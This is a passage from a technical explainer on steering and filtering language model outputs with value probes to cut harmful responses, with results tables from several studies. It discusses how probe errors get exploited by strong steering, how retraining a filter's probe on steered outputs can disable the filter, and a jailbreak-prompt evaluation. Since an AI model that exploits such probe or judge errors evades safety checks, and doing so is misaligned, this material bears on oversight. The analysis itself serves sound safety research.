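Einbinder and colleagues tested the filter on prompts from HH-RLHF, BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF, three public datasets that include many harmful requests. The share of harmless responses that the filter changed stayed close to α. The following table shows results on HH-RLHF, where the original model gave harmful responses to 16% of prompts:

| α | Harmful responses | Responses judged helpful | Responses left unchanged |
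|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 17.0% | 50.0% | 83% |
| 0.25 | 10.5% | 47.5% | 64% |
| 0.45 | 6.5% | 45.0% | 44% |
| 0.65 | 4.0% | 43.0% | 31% |
| 0.85 | 4.0% | 42.0% | 13% |

At α = 0.05, the filter did not measurably reduce harm. Reducing harm by about 60% required α = 0.45, which allows the filter to change almost half of the harmless responses. Some of the drop in helpfulness is desirable, because the judge was told to count complying with a harmful request as helpful.

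The filter sometimes made a response worse. When asked about Molotov cocktails, the original model declined and suggested safer topics, while the filtered version described what one consists of. If the value estimates were exact, the filter could not raise the expected harm, though it could still change an individual harmless response. An inaccurate probe may steer that response towards harm.

Einbinder and colleagues compared the filter with ARGS, CARDS and Controlled Decoding, all of which used the same probe. The filter's outputs were the most similar to the original model's on all three datasets. On HH-RLHF and BeaverTails, its responses were about as helpful as the other methods' or more helpful at a given level of safety, but it had no such advantage on PKU-SafeRLHF.

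The similarity results probably overstate the benefit of filtering. The other methods left no responses unchanged, even at their weakest settings. Controlled Decoding's weakest setting was β = 0.2, which changes the odds between two tokens by at most 22%. A change this small leaves the distribution nearly the same at each step, so much of the difference between individual responses may come from random sampling.

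In theory, filtering can also be less sensitive to errors in V. With β = 10 and errors of up to 0.05, reweighting can move up to 24% of the probability to the wrong tokens. A filter makes no mistakes if every candidate's true value is more than 0.05 from the limit, but it can do worse than reweighting if many values are close to the limit.

To test this, Einbinder and colleagues added random noise to the probe's estimates at every token. The noise level is the standard deviation of the noise divided by that of the estimates within a response. The table shows the share of harmful responses:

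| Dataset (harm without steering) | Method | No noise | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (16%) | Filter | 6.5% | 6.5% | 7.0% | 7.5% | 5.5% |
| | Controlled Decoding | 9.5% | 8.5% | 12.0% | 11.0% | 11.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF (24%) | Filter | 6.5% | 8.0% | 9.0% | 15.0% | 12.5% |
| | Controlled Decoding | 20.5% | 17.0% | 17.5% | 17.5% | 20.5% |
| BeaverTails (14%) | Filter | 7.5% | 9.5% | 8.5% | 11.0% | 10.5% |
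| | Controlled Decoding | 11.5% | 11.5% | 9.5% | 10.0% | 13.0% |

The filter had the lower harm rate in 14 of the 15 settings, but its rate was already lower without noise, and Controlled Decoding used β = 0.2 throughout. The test does not show that noise affects the filter less, since the highest noise level raised the filter's harm rate by 6 points on PKU-SafeRLHF and left Controlled Decoding's unchanged. The test also provides no evidence about TD targets, because both methods used the same outcome-trained probe.

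### What steering demands of the training target

All candidates at a given point share the same prompt, so within-prompt AUROC matters more for steering than pooled AUROC. Einbinder and colleagues' probe had a pooled AUROC of about 0.95 in the first quarter of responses on all three datasets. That figure may partly reflect differences between prompts.

The differences between candidates are also small. As shown earlier, the expected squared changes in V over a whole response add up to at most 0.25. In a 500-token response with 20 sentences, the typical change is therefore at most about 0.02 per token but can be as large as 0.11 per sentence. An error of 0.05 that varies between candidates would hide most differences between tokens but not those between sentences. This may be why Mudgal and colleagues got better results with blocks than with single tokens, and better with blocks of 32 tokens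 than with shorter ones.

Outcome labels are a very noisy way to learn such small differences. If two candidates have values near 0.5 that differ by 0.02, each needs more than 1,000 judged responses to bring the standard error of the difference down to 0.02. A probe can share information between prefixes, but it still has to learn a weak signal from noisy labels.

Steering is in principle a good use for bootstrapping because it relies on differences between values, where TD had its largest gains in Cheikhi and Russo's experiments. But for text, such gains depend on similar later activations having similar values. If they don't, one-step TD targets can erase the differences that steering needs.

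Errors matter more when choosing the best of many candidates. Suppose 40 candidate tokens have true values with a standard deviation of 0.022, and the probe's errors are independent with a standard deviation of 0.05. If both are normally distributed, the lowest estimate will be about 0.12 below the average, but the chosen token's true value will be only about 0.02 below it, so most of the apparent improvement is error. With 40 candidate sentences whose true values have a standard deviation of 0.11, the lowest estimate would be 0.26 below the average and the chosen sentence's true value 0.22 below it.

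Systematic errors are worse because the search can find them repeatedly. If the probe gives low scores to harmful text in an unusual style, strong steering will favour that style. In Liu and colleagues' summarisation test, FUDGE, Value Augmented Sampling and ARGS all got worse once the KL divergence exceeded 0.4. Neither outcome labels nor λ-returns prevented this. Filtering selects less strongly for the probe's errors because it accepts the first adequate candidate, but it still lets through harmful tokens with mistakenly low scores.

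A developer should therefore compare training targets by the harm rate of the steered outputs, at equal KL divergence or an equal rate of needless interventions. The judge that scores these outputs should preferably differ from the one that labelled the training data, since steering can exploit that judge's errors as well as the probe's.

### Steering changes the policy

When steering is applied at every step, the original V no longer describes the outputs. For example, with opening B blocked, the original probe still predicts 0.45 at prompt A when the correct value is now 0.1, so an alarm based on it would overstate the risk.

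The original model's value can also lead to the wrong choice. *Q♯* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example, restated here in terms of harm. The left branch always ends with a harm score of 0.9. On the right branch, the original model ends with a score of 1 in 95% of cases and 0 in 5%, so the branch's value is 0.95. The ordinary rule favors the left branch, and nearly always takes it when β is large. But a system that keeps steering could take the right branch and then choose the harmless ending.

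Applying the trade-off between harm and KL divergence to whole responses solves this problem. A token's weight then changes from e^(−βV) to the average of e^(−βJ) over the original model's continuations, where J is the final harm score. If the original model is equally likely to take either branch and β = 10, the ordinary rule selects the left branch 62% of the time, and the corrected rule selects it less than 1% of the time.

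With a yes-or-no judge, a probe that estimates the original V is enough to calculate the corrected weight:

1 − V + Ve^(−β)

For large β, this is almost 1 − V, the probability that the response will be harmless, so the rule samples from the model's own harmless responses. At prompt A, it chooses opening B with probability 0.1/0.55 = 0.18, whereas the ordinary rule with a large β almost never does. This choice is acceptable because later steps can still avoid the harmful continuations.

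Zhou and colleagues compared the corrected rule with Controlled Decoding on two mathematics datasets, using two Llama models with 8 billion parameters. Their method solved 0.6 to 2.2 percentage points more problems, with less than half the KL divergence in every case. It also collects training data differently, which may account for part of the gain.

Even if the original V is the right quantity, steering leads to prefixes that the original model seldom writes, and a probe may be inaccurate on them. Zhou and colleagues have the steered model write up to a random point and the original model finish the response, then train on the observed outcome at every prefix after the switch. The labels still describe the original model, but the prefixes resemble those the probe will score during steering. A second round of this training raised accuracy on the validation problems by about one point on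 each dataset.

Zhou and colleagues avoid bootstrapping because it can be unstable. But their data would also suit a linear probe with TD targets, since the original model generated each training segment in full and each segment ends in a verdict.

Liu and colleagues estimate the steered model's value instead. After the first round of training, they use the value function to steer the model, score the complete steered responses and train on those outcomes. On dialogue, the second round raised the average reward from 2.8 to 3.1, and a third raised it only to 3.15. On summarisation, the second round added only 0.05.

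They also tested the method on 200 jailbreak prompts, using Llama-3-8B-Instruct and a version without its safety training. The table shows the share of unsafe responses:

| Model that writes the response | No steering | Value function from the safety-trained model | Value function from the uncensored model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-trained | 7.1% | 3.9% | 2.5% |
| Uncensored | 34.7% | 19.0% | 13.8% |

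The uncensored model's value function worked best for both models, even though the other model follows a different policy. Liu and colleagues suggest this is because its training responses were more diverse, but those responses also contained far more harmful examples, which may have helped just as much. With only 200 prompts, the difference between 3.9% and 2.5% is about three responses. Every value function in this test had a second round of training on steered outputs, so the test does not show whether that round made the models safer.

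Retraining a filter's probe on steered responses can disable the filter. Suppose the first filter makes every steered response harmless. A new probe trained on those responses will correctly learn that the steered model's value is 0 at every prefix. If the developer replaces the old probe with the new one, the filter never intervenes, and the original model's harmful responses return. The filter's probe should therefore keep estimating the original model's value. A separate probe can be trained on steered responses to predict the risk of the complete system.

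Fine-tuning is different because it changes the activations for a given text as well as the text that the model writes. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, trained a 1-billion-parameter model to prefer responses that either a text classifier or probes scored as less toxic. Training with the classifier reduced toxicity from 23% to 11%. Afterward, probes trained before the fine-tuning had an AUROC of 0.87, and newly trained probes had 0.77. Training with ten probes reduced toxicity to 15%, and both old and new probes then had an AUROC of 0.99.

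The results come from one run per method and a 100-prompt test, so the exact figures are uncertain, but they show that retraining a probe doesn't always improve it. One possible reason is that toxic responses had become rarer, which left fewer positive examples for training. Successful steering creates the same shortage, so a developer who retrains a probe on steered outputs should also keep harmful responses from the original model and correct for the proportion of the data they make up.
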